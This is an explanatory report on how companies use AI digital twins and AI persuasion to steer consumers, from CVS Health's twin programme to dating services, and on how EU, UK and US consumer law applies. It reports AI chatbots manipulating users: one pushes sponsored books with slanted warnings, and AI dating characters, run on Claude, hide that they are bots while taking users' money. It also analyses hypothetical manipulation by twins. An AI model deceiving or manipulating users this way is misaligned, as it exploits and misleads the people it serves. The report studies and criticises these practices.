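The best-documented commercial programme, run by the large US pharmacy and health company CVS Health, tests ideas on groups of twins. Srikant Narasimhan, the company's vice president for customer experience and insights, describes it in a white paper, *The Flight Simulator for Management*. According to the paper, CVS used technology from Simile and 2.9 million consented responses from more than 400,000 participants, covering over 200 behavioural scenarios. IT Brew's *How CVS Health is exploring digital twin technology* reports that CVS now has more than 100,000 twins and that its venture capital arm has invested in Simile. The responses come from AI-moderated interviews, and the data includes political affiliation.

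In its simplest use, the programme replaces a survey. CVS wanted to know which parts of a patient's experience affect whether she keeps taking her medicine. Its researchers made the twins choose between competing factors, so they couldn't call everything important. Trust in the pharmacy and confidence that it handles medicines correctly came first, followed by convenience, such as easy refills. When the researchers then questioned simulated patients who didn't take their medicine as prescribed, the answers mentioned confusing instructions, anxiety about when to refill and experiences of the service.

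Other tests follow twins over simulated days or weeks. CVS varied how often reminders arrived, what educational material said and how benefits worked to see which combinations made the twins more inclined to refill a prescription or use a clinical service. It has also begun to simulate conversations with staff and plans to model whole markets.

CVS Health argues that using twins improves care and spares patients. Researchers may have to ask real patients to relive bad medical experiences, or to explain why they didn't take their medicine when they feel ashamed or afraid to discuss it. They may also repeatedly test ideas that are never put into practice. With twins, they can discard bad ideas before a costly pilot and consider people with chronic conditions, whom surveys often miss. The company says it still relies on live studies to decide high-stakes questions.

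This case is strong when the result is a clearer label or an easier refill, because the patient gets her medicine and CVS gets the sale. Fierce Healthcare's *A look at how CVS is leaning on 'agentic twins'* quotes Narasimhan as expecting easier digital tools to make patients "more willing to start, and therefore stay with us". The white paper mentions growth in prescriptions as a research aim. To prepare for a national launch of pet prescriptions, CVS used twins to study the emotions behind pet ownership, then tested six concepts within three days to find which were more likely to lead to prescriptions. An advertisement could easily exploit an owner's affection for her dog, even though that affection isn't a weakness.

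It is clearer that the twins are convenient than that they are accurate. CVS reports that its simulations agreed with its known findings up to 95% of the time. But it also adjusts the twins using past survey answers and experimental results. If those included the findings used to test the twins, the 95% figure would be weak evidence of accuracy. Answers about shame are especially hard to check, since CVS uses twins partly because it is difficult to ask real patients. A patient can refuse to answer, but her twin can't, and if the twin's answers are right, they show which fears would influence her.

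### Testing on a population and targeting one person

If CVS tries ten reminders on 10,000 twins and sends the best one to all its patients, the people behind the twins get the same reminder as everyone else. Their data helped CVS choose it, much as survey answers would have. To target an individual patient, CVS would instead try the reminders on that patient's twin and send the patient the one that worked best on the twin. The white paper describes only the first method.

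Individual errors tend to cancel out in a large group, so twins that predict individual patients poorly may still help identify a reminder that works well for most patients. But errors that all the twins share don't cancel out, so if every twin is as easy to persuade as Chen's simulated customers, adding another 100,000 won't fix the problem.

Population testing can also produce manipulation, for example if the winning reminder frightens patients with an exaggerated risk. For Susser and colleagues, manipulation doesn't have to be targeted, but it is more worrying when it is. A company can move towards targeting in small steps. The white paper praises twins for letting a company sample exactly the group it cares about, such as Spanish-speaking carers in Texas who have left a pharmacy loyalty programme. A message designed for that group is already much more personal than a general reminder.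 If the company keeps each twin linked to a customer record, it can target one person without new technology.

The table separates what companies and researchers have documented from what they could do with the same tools. There is no documented case of a company using a person's twin to manipulate that person.

| Route | Documented | Possible, but not documented |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing messages | CVS Health tests messages on groups of twins; Han and colleagues predicted individual ratings in a study | Sending a user whatever worked best on her own twin |
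| Removing or ordering options | Simulated dates filter matches in the Ye and colleagues prototype | Ordering matches to prevent cancellations |
| Scores and openers | The same prototype produces both | Raising a score to keep a user; rehearsing openers on the recipient's twin |
| Familiar voice | Baradari and colleagues tested a talking avatar | Having a twin talk its user out of leaving |
| Highest price | CVS Health lists pricing among the things that simulations can test | Setting a personal price from the user's twin |

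### A matchmaker that earns money when users stay

A dating service that charges by the month has a conflict of interest, because it loses two customers when a match succeeds. At €30 a month each, two people who meet and leave after two months pay a total of €120, while two who search for a year pay €720.

The service can't profit from failed matches alone, since users who only have bad dates will leave and happy couples recommend the service to their friends. The most profitable dates may be those that keep users hopeful without ending their search.

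A twin could help the service arrange such dates, though probably not very precisely. The speed-dating results of Joel and colleagues suggest that a service can't identify a user's ideal match and hold him back, but it may be able to tell who is generally popular. It could then wait to show a user its most popular members until her twin suggests that she is about to leave.

This could happen without anyone planning it. Suppose the company tests two ways of ranking matches each month and keeps whichever leads to more renewals. After a few years, the ranking might be very good at prolonging users' searches, even though no employee chose that aim. Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation has to be intentional, so they might not count this. Klenk's account fits better, since the company wanted renewals and didn't care how the ranking produced them.

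The service could instead judge its rankings by whether users say, some months later, that they found what they were looking for. It could also charge a fixed fee for the whole search, so that it wouldn't earn more by prolonging it. But it would then save money by ending each search quickly, and might be tempted to tell Emma and Michael that they are a better match than they are.

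## How much personality-based persuasion changes what people do

A company gains from testing messages on a user's digital twin only if messages matched to her personality change what she does. Many experiments on such messages measure opinions instead of actions, and a user who finds a message convincing may still cancel her subscription.

### Advertisements matched to personality

*Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) measured purchases and app installs in three Facebook advertising campaigns that reached more than 3.7 million people. Facebook let advertisers target people by the pages they had liked, so the researchers could run the campaigns without giving their audience a personality test. They used an older database of likes and personality scores to find pages popular with each personality type. Liking "Stargate"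 counted as a sign of introversion, and liking "Making People Laugh" as a sign of extraversion.

Researchers wrote some advertisements for a British beauty retailer to suit extraverted women and others to suit introverted women, then showed both kinds to both groups. Of about 1.58 million women who saw an advertisement that matched their supposed type, 238 bought something, compared with 152 of about 1.55 million who saw a mismatched one. Matching raised the odds of a purchase by 54% but made no difference to clicks.

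The second campaign promoted a crossword app to people high or low in openness. Matching the advertisement to a person's openness raised the odds of installing the app by 31%, but the gain came almost entirely from people low in openness. In that group, 0.96% installed the app after a matching advertisement and 0.41% after a mismatched one.

In the third campaign, the team promoted a puzzle game to an audience that leaned towards introversion. The company's usual text advertised "intense action", while the tailored text offered a puzzle to wind down with after a hard day. The tailored version raised the install rate from 0.32% to 0.37%. This comparison is the most useful for a company because it tested the tailored text against an ordinary advertisement rather than one written for the wrong personality.

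Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected in a 2018 letter that Facebook had not assigned the advertisements at random. Its software chooses who in an audience sees each advertisement, favouring people it predicts will respond. The people who saw one version may therefore have differed from those who saw the other in ways unrelated to the personality match. In the crossword campaign, the matching advertisement reached 18,210 users low in openness and the mismatched one reached 8,926, whereas random assignment would have split them about evenly. This group also produced nearly all of that campaign's effect.

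Matz and colleagues replied that Facebook's software was highly unlikely to explain their results. The beauty campaign gives them some support, because each kind of advertisement sold better to the women it was written for. An advertisement that merely reached keener shoppers should have sold more to both groups. Still, if an advertisement starts well, software that learns from early responses may find likely buyers for it faster, which would exaggerate a real effect.

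The testing tools that advertising platforms offer have the same problem. *The A-B Test Deception* explains that they can show each advertisement to a different, optimised mix of users. The American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?* (2025) still advises advertisers to keep using them if they only want to know which version will do best on the same platform. By the same logic, the 54% may be a fair estimate of what a retailer could gain from this method on Facebook, but it is a poor guide to how much the personality match itself changes a woman's decision.

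### Messages that language models write

Tailoring a message to personality used to require a person to write a separate version for each personality type. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), Matz, Teeny and colleagues had ChatGPT write the versions instead. Across four studies with 1,788 participants, its personalised messages influenced people more than its general ones. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024) reports a similar advantage for political advertisements that fit the reader's personality. A company could use this method with only a user's Big Five scores, without building a digital twin.

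These studies mainly show that people find matched messages more persuasive, which is weaker evidence of influence than a purchase would be. The advantage also doesn't appear in every study. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), messages from a language model changed people's political attitudes, but customised messages did little better than a single generic one.

### Two results that seem to conflict

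People often cite two studies on opposite sides of this question. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4 was much more persuasive than human debaters when it had a few facts about its opponent. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that personal information added very little to AI's persuasiveness.

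| | Salvi and colleagues | Hackenburg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 900 in the United States | 76,977 in the UK |
| What the model knew | Gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation | The person's initial opinion and reasons for it; in some versions, also nine demographic and political facts |
| Setting | A timed debate in which participants argued a side they were given | An open conversation of two to ten turns |
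| Topics | 30 political and social questions | 707 political issues |
| Main comparison | GPT-4 with personal facts against a human without them | AI with personal information against AI without it |
| Result | 81.2% higher odds of greater agreement with the opponent | 0.43 points more opinion change on a 100-point scale |

Much of the conflict disappears when GPT-4 with personal facts is compared with GPT-4 without them. In the debates, GPT-4 without personal facts had 21.9% higher odds of persuading an opponent than a human did, though that difference could be due to chance. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 gives 1.49, so the facts raised GPT-4's odds by about 49%. This result only just reached statistical significance, with about 150 debates in each group, and the true effect could be much smaller. Researchers sometimes confuse the two comparisons. For example, *Successive Training Stages and Large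 Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites the 81.2% as the gain over a persuader without personal data, although the figure compares GPT-4 with personal facts to a human.

In most groups, participants ended up more convinced of the side they had been told to argue. The exception was the group that debated GPT-4 when it had personal facts about them. Part of its advantage may therefore have come from stopping people from talking themselves into their assigned side, rather than from changing a view they already held.

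In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, no method of personalisation added more than one point. Two versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently. Telling a model to use facts and evidence added 2.3 points compared with simply telling it to be persuasive.

How much the model was allowed to say could explain some of the remaining difference. Salvi and colleagues limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, so it had to choose its arguments. Personal facts barely changed its style, but the team suspects they changed which issues it raised. In the larger study, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 factual claims per conversation when told to use information. With that many claims, some will probably suit the listener even if the model knows nothing about her. If this explanation is right, personalisation should matter more for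 a single line on a cancellation page than for a long chat.

Neither study gave the model a personality profile. Salvi and colleagues expect a profile to produce stronger effects. But Hackenburg and colleagues gave their models people's own reasons for their opinions, which seem at least as useful for changing those opinions as an extraversion score.

### Changing an opinion and getting someone to act

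Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured behaviour directly in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. They had AI models talk to 14,779 UK adults about either one of eight real petitions or a neutral topic. Participants counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. The persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in the other.

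Across 15 combinations of models and conversation types, the effect on opinions was almost uncorrelated with the effect on signatures (a correlation of 0.05). Instructing the model to supply facts worked well for changing opinions but was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures. Opinions shifted mainly among people who didn't yet support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did.

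These experiments didn't test personalisation, but they make the 0.43-point result harder to apply to a dating service. A method that barely changes political opinions might be more effective at getting a hesitant user to click "renew", or it might have no effect.

Donation experiments have had mixed results. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), appeals tailored to the reader's demographic group raised donations in one study but not in another. Appeals tailored to the wrong group consistently did worse than generic ones, so a service that relies on an inaccurate twin could lose customers that an ordinary message would have kept. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes other charity experiments in which researchers varied a chatbot's emotional language and personality. This changed how much people trusted the chatbot and felt it understood them, but did not consistently change how much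 they gave.

The largest effect on a consumer choice came from a chatbot that used no personality profile. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* reports an experiment in which 2,012 e-book readers in the United States chose a book using either an ordinary search page or a chatbot. The researchers randomly labelled a fifth of the books as sponsored. When they told the chatbot to promote these books, 61.2% of its users picked one, compared with 22.4% of those who used the search page.

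The chatbot often linked a sponsored book to what the reader had said, and readers chose sponsored books more often in conversations where it did this more. Two other tactics, adding warnings about the other books and describing them dully, were more strongly associated with sponsored choices. The chatbot chose its own tactics, so the study can't show how much each one contributed. It does show that a company can steer people effectively using only what they type during one conversation. The stakes were low, though. Only about a third of participants kept their book when offered a dollar instead, and this share was about the same whether or not the chatbot had pushed them.

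### Choosing messages by predicted reaction

The most direct test of a twin would be to send each person the message that worked best on their twin and record what the person did. Han and colleagues' study of smokers came close, but the team didn't send anyone a message because of a twin's prediction. On a five-point scale, the messages the twins ranked highest had average human ratings less than half a point below those of the messages people rated best.

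In a 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn of a live conversation, the software generated at least 12 possible replies and showed the participant the one predicted to change their mind most. Choosing replies this way increased opinion change by 2.3 points for freely downloadable models and about 0.6 for commercial ones. Giving the predictor personal data added less than one point.

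The predictor had learned from the reactions of thousands of real people. A twin built from one user's questionnaire lacks such data, so it might do worse. It could also do better if it captured something about her that the predictor's demographic and political facts did not include.

Researchers could test whether individual twins make messages more persuasive by randomly dividing users into three groups. One group would receive the message that worked best on each user's own twin, another the message that worked best on a stranger's twin, and the third the message that worked best across all twins. If the first and third groups behaved the same way, the individual twins would have added nothing. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) says that even weak twins can help narrow down a list of options, but that their answers shouldn't be treated as confirmation without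 human results.

### When a score helps to make itself true

A compatibility score can change behaviour even if nobody tailors a message. OkCupid's *We Experiment On Human Beings!* describes how the dating site tested this in 2014. Its founder, Christian Rudder, worried that the match percentage might work only because users believed in it. According to Quartz's *OkCupid experimented on users and proved everyone just looks at the pictures*, the site told some pairs with a 30% match that they were a 90% match, and later gave them the true figure.

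The Independent's *'That's how websites work'* reports that the false score made these pairs more likely to answer each other and to exchange at least four messages, which OkCupid counts as a real conversation. OkCupid also told some good matches that they were bad. Pairs were most likely to have a conversation when they were a good match and were told so. But when only one of these was true, "the mere myth of compatibility works just as well as the truth," as Rudder put it.

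The company reported this test itself, Prisco (2014) says it used a "small sample" of couples, and four messages don't amount to a relationship. Still, the result means that a service can't check a score like Emma and Michael's 87% just by seeing whether high-scoring pairs get on.

Suppose a service tosses a coin to score each of 10,000 pairs, so that half see 90% and half see 30%. If seeing the higher number raises the chance of a real conversation from 10% to 15%, the high-scoring pairs will have 750 conversations and the others 500. The service could truthfully advertise that high-scoring pairs are 50% more likely to have a conversation, even though the score contains no information about them.

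A simulation makes the error harder to notice, because the report on the twins' date gives users a story that seems to justify the score. If the service trains its software on successful matches, the software will learn partly from successes its own scores produced. Something similar could happen in hiring if an interviewer who has read that a candidate is an 89% fit asks easier questions and interprets vague answers generously.

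A service can test its score without lying by introducing some pairs at random and not showing them the score. If the score still predicts which pairs get along, it contains real information. OkCupid's score passed a similar test. Among pairs who were shown a high score, those who had actually scored high talked more than those who hadn't.

### What a small effect is worth to a company

In the puzzle-game campaign, the tailored advertisement led to about 3,740 installs per million people reached and the usual one to about 3,240, a difference of 500. If a dating service with a million users gained 500 subscribers this way, each paying €30 a month, it would earn an extra €15,000 a month.

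The same relative effect is worth much more when people are already close to a decision. Suppose a million users reach the renewal page and 30% of them renew. The tailored advertisement raised the odds of an install by about 15%. The same increase in the odds of renewing would raise the share who renew to 33%, adding about 30,000 renewals and €900,000 in the first month. This is only an illustration, because an effect on installing a game may not carry over to renewing a subscription.

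Whether a company runs the simulations could depend on their cost. Trying 20 messages ten times each on a million twins takes 200 million simulated replies, which would cost €200,000 at a tenth of a cent each. That is far more than a gain of €15,000 but well below a gain of €900,000. A company could also write one message for each personality type and get some of the benefit for almost nothing.

To an individual user, the effect looks small in both cases. About 1,999 out of 2,000 people would have made the same decision about the game anyway, and so would 97 out of 100 on the renewal page. But the average could hide a much larger effect on a few people, such as those who are lonely or recently divorced. Neither the service nor the users could tell which 30,000 renewals the message had caused, so any one user would find it hard to show that the message had harmed her.

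### Fading, learning and life outside the experiment

Persuasion wears off, at least partly. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again a month after their political conversations with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the original change in opinion remained. This fading protects voters more than subscribers. A user who regrets renewing a monthly plan can cancel after one payment, but if the message persuaded her to buy a full year, the company keeps the money after the effect has faded.

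People can also learn to resist persuasion. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants learned how language models work by playing the part of one in training. This reduced their odds of giving in to a persuasive AI by 42%, although the result was only just statistically significant. In the e-book experiment, the share of participants who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points once they learned that the chatbot had been promoting certain titles.

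Warnings at the moment of persuasion have had less effect. When the e-book researchers told readers that the chatbot would promote some books and labelled those books "Sponsored", 55.5% still chose one, a drop small enough to be due to chance. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (2025) tested a pop-up that appeared when a political message fitted the reader's personality closely enough to suggest targeting, but the matched messages kept their advantage. A label on an offer tested on a user's digital twin would tell her what the company had done, but it might not change her decision.

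Most of the conversation experiments also paid people to take part, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many would sit through a long political discussion with an AI for free. A dating service has less trouble getting attention, because its users open the app themselves and want to know what it has found for them. They also deal with the same company for months, whereas the e-book readers used their chatbot only once. Over time, they might trust its suggestions more, or notice that an offer appears whenever they try to leave.

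## What consumer-protection law says about steering by simulation

When a service uses a prediction about a user to show her an offer whenever she tries to leave, data-protection law governs the prediction and consumer-protection law governs the offer. Consumer-protection law applies even if she consented to every use of her data.

Consumer law in the EU, UK and US prohibits companies from deceiving people, whether by making a false statement or by leaving out something important. Companies must not put unfair pressure on people, and they must take extra care with those who are easier to harm, such as children. They must also make clear when they are trying to sell something, so they can't disguise an advertisement as a friend's advice. They may still learn what their customers like and use that to sell to them, as shops have long done.

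### The EU's general rules on unfair selling

The main EU statute is the European Parliament and Council's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005). It covers how companies treat consumers before, during and after a sale, and it applies to companies outside the EU that target people inside it. An employer that questions a job applicant's digital twin isn't selling her anything, so the directive doesn't help her in a pay negotiation.

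A practice is misleading if it contains false information or gives a false overall impression, and is likely to make the average consumer make a decision she wouldn't otherwise have made. Leaving out information she needs or hiding a commercial purpose can also be misleading.

A practice is aggressive if harassment, coercion or undue influence is likely to significantly impair a consumer's freedom of choice and so change her decision. Undue influence means exploiting a position of power to apply pressure in a way that significantly limits her ability to make an informed decision.

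A general clause prohibits practices that these two rules miss if those practices fall short of professional diligence and are likely to materially distort consumers' economic behaviour. Professional diligence means the skill, care and good faith that people can expect from a trader.

EU law defines the average consumer as reasonably well informed, observant and cautious. In a 2024 case about the Italian lender Compass Banca, the EU Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases can still impair such a person's decisions. A company that uses digital twins to search for its customers' biases therefore can't assume that the law treats those customers as free of bias.

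When a practice affects an identifiable group that is vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity, authorities judge it by the average member of that group. This test is poorly suited to digital twins, because a twin could show when an otherwise resilient person is easiest to influence. The rules on aggressive practices partly address this by requiring authorities to consider whether the trader knowingly exploited a specific misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement. That might include a recent divorce, but it wouldn't include ordinary boredom.

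Suppose a dating service tells a user on its cancellation page that most people her age have already found someone, because that remark worked best on her digital twin. If the remark is false, it is probably misleading. If it is true, an authority would have to decide whether it amounts to pressure from a position of power. The service has a kind of power because it knows what worries her and she is unaware of this, but she can still dismiss the remark with one click.

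### Manipulative interfaces and manipulative AI

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from designing or running their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. That describes steering well, but the rule covers only platforms, which publish content for their users, and exempts most small companies. A dating site with open profiles is probably a platform, while a pharmacy that messages its own customers isn't. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) points out that Article 25 also excludes practices that the 2005 directive or the GDPR already covers. Most attempts to keep a paying subscriber fall under one or the other.

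The AI Act has banned manipulative and exploitative AI systems since February 2025. According to Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, each ban has several conditions and applies only to systems that meet all of them. The table applies the manipulation ban to the remark on the cancellation page.

| Condition | Does the remark meet it? |
|---|---|
| The AI system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Arguably, if the service chose the remark because it plays on loneliness |
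| The aim or effect is to distort behaviour materially by appreciably impairing an informed decision | Arguably; the aim is enough, so a poor twin is no defence |
| The person takes a decision she would not otherwise have taken | For some users, though nobody can tell which |
| The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to | Probably not, if she loses one month's fee of €30 |

Most commercial steering would escape the ban because it wouldn't meet the last condition. Harm can be psychological or financial, and it can build up over time, so years of prolonged searching might count even if one renewal doesn't. Because the Act also mentions harm to groups, a regulator could argue that 30,000 unwanted renewals harm users as a group, but a €30 loss doesn't obviously become significant just because many people each suffer one. The ban would apply much more clearly to a gambling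 site that used a twin to find the message that brings an addicted customer back.

The other ban covers AI that exploits vulnerabilities. According to Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*, the vulnerability must come from age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation, and the threshold of significant harm also applies. Severe depression could count as a disability and heavy debt as an economic situation. The Commission's guidelines exclude loneliness because people in any social or economic position can feel lonely, but exploiting it could still fall under the manipulation ban.

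The law firm Freshfields cites the same guidelines' example of a deceptive technique, a chatbot that uses a synthetic voice to pass as a friend or relative. A dating service would come close to this if its avatar spoke as a man the user had met and asked her not to leave, unless the service clearly labelled the avatar. WSGR Data Advisor notes that the ban doesn't cover personalised recommendations that rely on transparent algorithms and on users' own preferences and controls. Fines for breaking either ban can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

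### The duty to disclose an AI

Since 2 August 2026, providers of AI systems that interact directly with people in the EU have had to inform them that they are dealing with AI, unless that's obvious. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* says the notice must come at the start of the first interaction and that providers should interpret the exception narrowly. Breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. The Commission adopted its guidelines on these duties less than two weeks before the duties took effect. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* describes the guidelines as non-binding but likely to shape enforcement.

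If Emma's twin writes to the real Michael on its own, the service must tell him that he is talking to an AI. This disclosure duty doesn't cover exchanges between machines, so nobody has to disclose anything if the twins talk only to each other. It also doesn't apply when Emma sends Michael an opener that the service rehearsed on his twin, because the AI reaches him through a human. The duty therefore doesn't cover the simulations a company uses to decide what to tell people.

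Two related duties cover small parts of the gap. A company that uses a cloned voice or face must say so if people might otherwise think the recording is real. A company that uses emotion recognition must tell the people it analyses. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions from biometric data, such as a voice, so this duty doesn't apply to a service that predicts a low mood from typed messages.

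Since 2 December 2026, the Act has also required machine-readable marks on text, images and audio generated by AI systems that were on the market before August. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists recruitment tools as high-risk, but the July amendments postponed the main duties for such tools to December 2027. An employer that interviews twins today must comply with the bans and the disclosure rules, but not yet with the requirements on testing, record-keeping and human oversight.

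### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a regulation to replace the 2005 directive. It would keep the directive's substance and add rules on manipulative design, addictive features and unfair personalisation. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) discussed the act's treatment of addictive design on 1 December, when it was still a proposal. Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions, and the rules would apply only a year after entering into force, which means December 2027 at the earliest.

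The proposed EU Digital Fairness Act would extend the ban on manipulative interfaces from platforms to every trader with an online interface. Its blacklist of ten practices would include repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision, such as a cancellation page that keeps asking them to reconsider. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) points out that the proposal also confirms that continuing to use a service is a commercial decision. This would make it harder for a free dating service that kept people scrolling to argue that it had sold them nothing.

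A person's circumstances could also make her vulnerable if they are grave enough to impair her judgement. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) argues in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that tiredness, distress or loneliness can change how anyone responds to commercial pressure, and that companies infer such weaknesses from behaviour. On that view the gravity test is too strict, because a company can profit from moods far milder than grief. She also criticises the proposal for mostly requiring an off switch for addictive features rather than requiring companies to leave them off by default.

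Companies could no longer target advertisements using profiling based on special category data, so a provider could not choose advertisements based on a twin's answers about depression. The Commission's impact assessment had favoured a broader ban on advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but the Commission dropped it, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog.

### Deception and unfairness in the United States

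The FTC Act prohibits deceptive and unfair practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. A small loss to many people can be a substantial injury, so the 30,000 renewals count for more here than under the AI Act.

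The closest precedent is the FTC's case against BetterHelp, an online therapy company that agreed in 2023 to pay $7.8 million. New users filled out an intake questionnaire on topics including depression, medication and previous therapy, and BetterHelp promised to keep the answers private. According to the FTC, BetterHelp gave email addresses and health information to companies including Facebook and Snapchat for advertising. The FTC alleged, for example, that it told Facebook which people had been in therapy before so that Facebook could find similar people to target. The FTC treated the broken promises as deceptive and the sharing of health data without express consent as unfair. The order bans BetterHelp from sharing health data for advertising and requires it to ask the recipients to delete the data they received.

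A provider that asked 22 questions about depression "to find you a better match", then let advertisers question the twin, would be in much the same position. The precedent is weaker when a service uses the twin to influence its own customers, because it has shared nothing and may never have promised not to use the answers this way.

It is also unclear whether hidden persuasion is unfair in the FTC's sense. In 2022 Epic Games, which makes Fortnite, agreed to pay $245 million over designs that led players to buy things by accident, such as a single button press that charged them immediately. But a lonely user who renews her subscription does so on purpose, so the FTC would have to show that the service injured her by changing her mind.

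### Companion chatbots and personal prices

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI's owner, to explain how their companion chatbots work. It asked how they make money from users' engagement and what they do with personal information from conversations. The orders were for a study and did not accuse the companies of wrongdoing, but the same questions would apply to a dating avatar.

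States have gone further. A New York law in force since November 2025 requires companion chatbots to disclose that they aren't human at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours in a long one. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires a notice if a reasonable person might think the chatbot was human, and lets injured users sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Both laws also require a plan for users who express suicidal thoughts. A twin that keeps up a relationship with a user could fall under either law, but neither requires the company to disclose what it tested on the user's twin beforehand.

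Rules on personalised prices also rely mainly on disclosure. Since 2022, EU law has required online traders to tell consumers when automated decision-making has personalised a price, but not what the price would otherwise have been. New York has required a notice since November 2025: "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." The New York law exempts discounts below the price in a customer's existing subscription, so a service could use a customer's twin to find the smallest discount that would stop her from cancelling, and it would not have to display the notice.

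The proposed Digital Fairness Act would ban personalised prices outright when a trader uses profiling to set them in a way reasonably likely to cause harm and knows "with reasonable certainty" that the customer is a minor or vulnerable. Traders would not have to collect more data to find out whether a customer is a minor or vulnerable.

### The United Kingdom

The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 replaced the UK's version of the EU directive in April 2025. It keeps the general clause and the rules on misleading and aggressive practices, and it recognises that a person's circumstances can make her vulnerable, which the EU is only now proposing to do. The Competition and Markets Authority can decide that a company has broken these rules and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without first going to court. The government scheduled the Act's rules on subscription reminders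 and easier cancellation to start later.

### A dating network with three AI profiles in every four

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a clear-cut case in which a studio in China ran dating apps for users in the United States. The studio advertised the apps as fully human, although about three in four profiles were AI characters that ran on Anthropic's own model, Claude. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 of these characters sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people, an average of up to 94 per person.

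Users paid for messages with coins they bought in the app. The studio instructed the characters never to admit they were automated and to deflect requests for video calls. Its software generated fake likes and visitors and tracked which users had begun to suspect a bot. When a user wanted proof, real people appeared on video, and the studio paid them by the message or call.

The apps meet every element of deception, since the claim was false, a reasonable user would believe it, and few people would have paid to flirt with these characters had they known the characters were software. The FTC has acted against cruder versions of this practice. In 2014, JDI Dating, which used invented profiles to get people to buy memberships, agreed to pay about $616,000. In the EU, the apps would also break the duty to disclose an AI. Undisclosed twins of real people would have broken the same rules.

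### Three cases

| Practice | Probable result | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| A dating service raises a compatibility score to keep a user | Unlawful in the EU, UK and US | Very little |
| It times a subscription offer to a predicted low mood | Unclear | How serious the mood is, what the service knows and how hard it pushes |
| A pharmacy sends a medicine reminder that it tested on twins | Lawful | Exaggerated risks or a hidden payment |

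Suppose the software scores a pair at 55%, but the service shows them 87% because one of them is about to cancel. The figure is false and is meant to change a paying customer's decision, which is enough to break the law under all three systems. It doesn't matter if the two get on well afterwards. OkCupid's 2014 experiment, which told poorly matched pairs that they were a 90% match, would be risky today for the same reason, even though the site later revealed the truth.

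The case is harder when a service accurately reports its simulation's result, such as 87% compatibility, but the score doesn't predict how real dates will go. Users will read the score as a forecast, though the service could say it only summarises a simulation. Under EU law, authorities can ask a trader to prove a factual claim and treat the claim as inaccurate if the proof is inadequate. The FTC expects companies to have a reasonable basis for objective claims before they make them. In 2018 the UK's Advertising Standards Authority banned an eHarmony poster that promised a "scientifically proven matching system", because the company couldn't show that its users had a better chance of finding lasting love. A provider that advertises 87% compatibility without testing the score on real dates is likely to face similar action.

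Suppose the discount in the subscription offer is genuine, and the service sends the offer on an evening when the twin's answers suggest that the user feels low. Nothing in the offer is false. The service has hidden why it chose that evening, but an authority might not consider this information she needed to decide. The practice could still be aggressive if her mood reflects a bereavement or an illness, and the service knows this and adds pressure, such as a countdown.

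The service may not know which customers are vulnerable. Suppose one user in ten feels low on a given evening, and the software flags 80% of them but also 20% of everyone else. Out of 1,000 users, it flags 80 who feel low and 180 who don't, so only about 31% of flagged users feel low. The service could truthfully deny knowing that any one customer was vulnerable. Less accurate software would therefore give the service a better defence, even though it meant to exploit low moods either way. The AI Act avoids this problem by counting a practice's aim as well as its effect, but its ban is limited to significant harm, which a discounted subscription will rarely cause.

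In the EU and UK, data-protection law may be easier to use than consumer-protection law, because a record that a user is depressed is health data even if the record is wrong. In the United States, the service would face the most legal risk if it had promised to use the user's answers only for matching.

The medicine reminder is accurate and comes openly from the patient's pharmacy. If the pharmacy tested ten versions on groups of twins, as CVS Health describes doing with other messages, and sent everyone the clearest one, it exploited no one's weakness and helped people do what they and their doctors had already decided to do. US health-privacy law lets pharmacies send refill reminders without the patient's written authorisation, as long as any payment from a drug maker covers no more than the reasonable cost of sending them. The conclusion would change if the winning message exaggerated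 the danger of missing a dose, or if it steered patients to a more expensive brand without revealing that the manufacturer had paid for the message.

### The problem of proof

A user sees the offer but not the 200 simulated replies the service used to choose it, so she has little reason to ask for her data.

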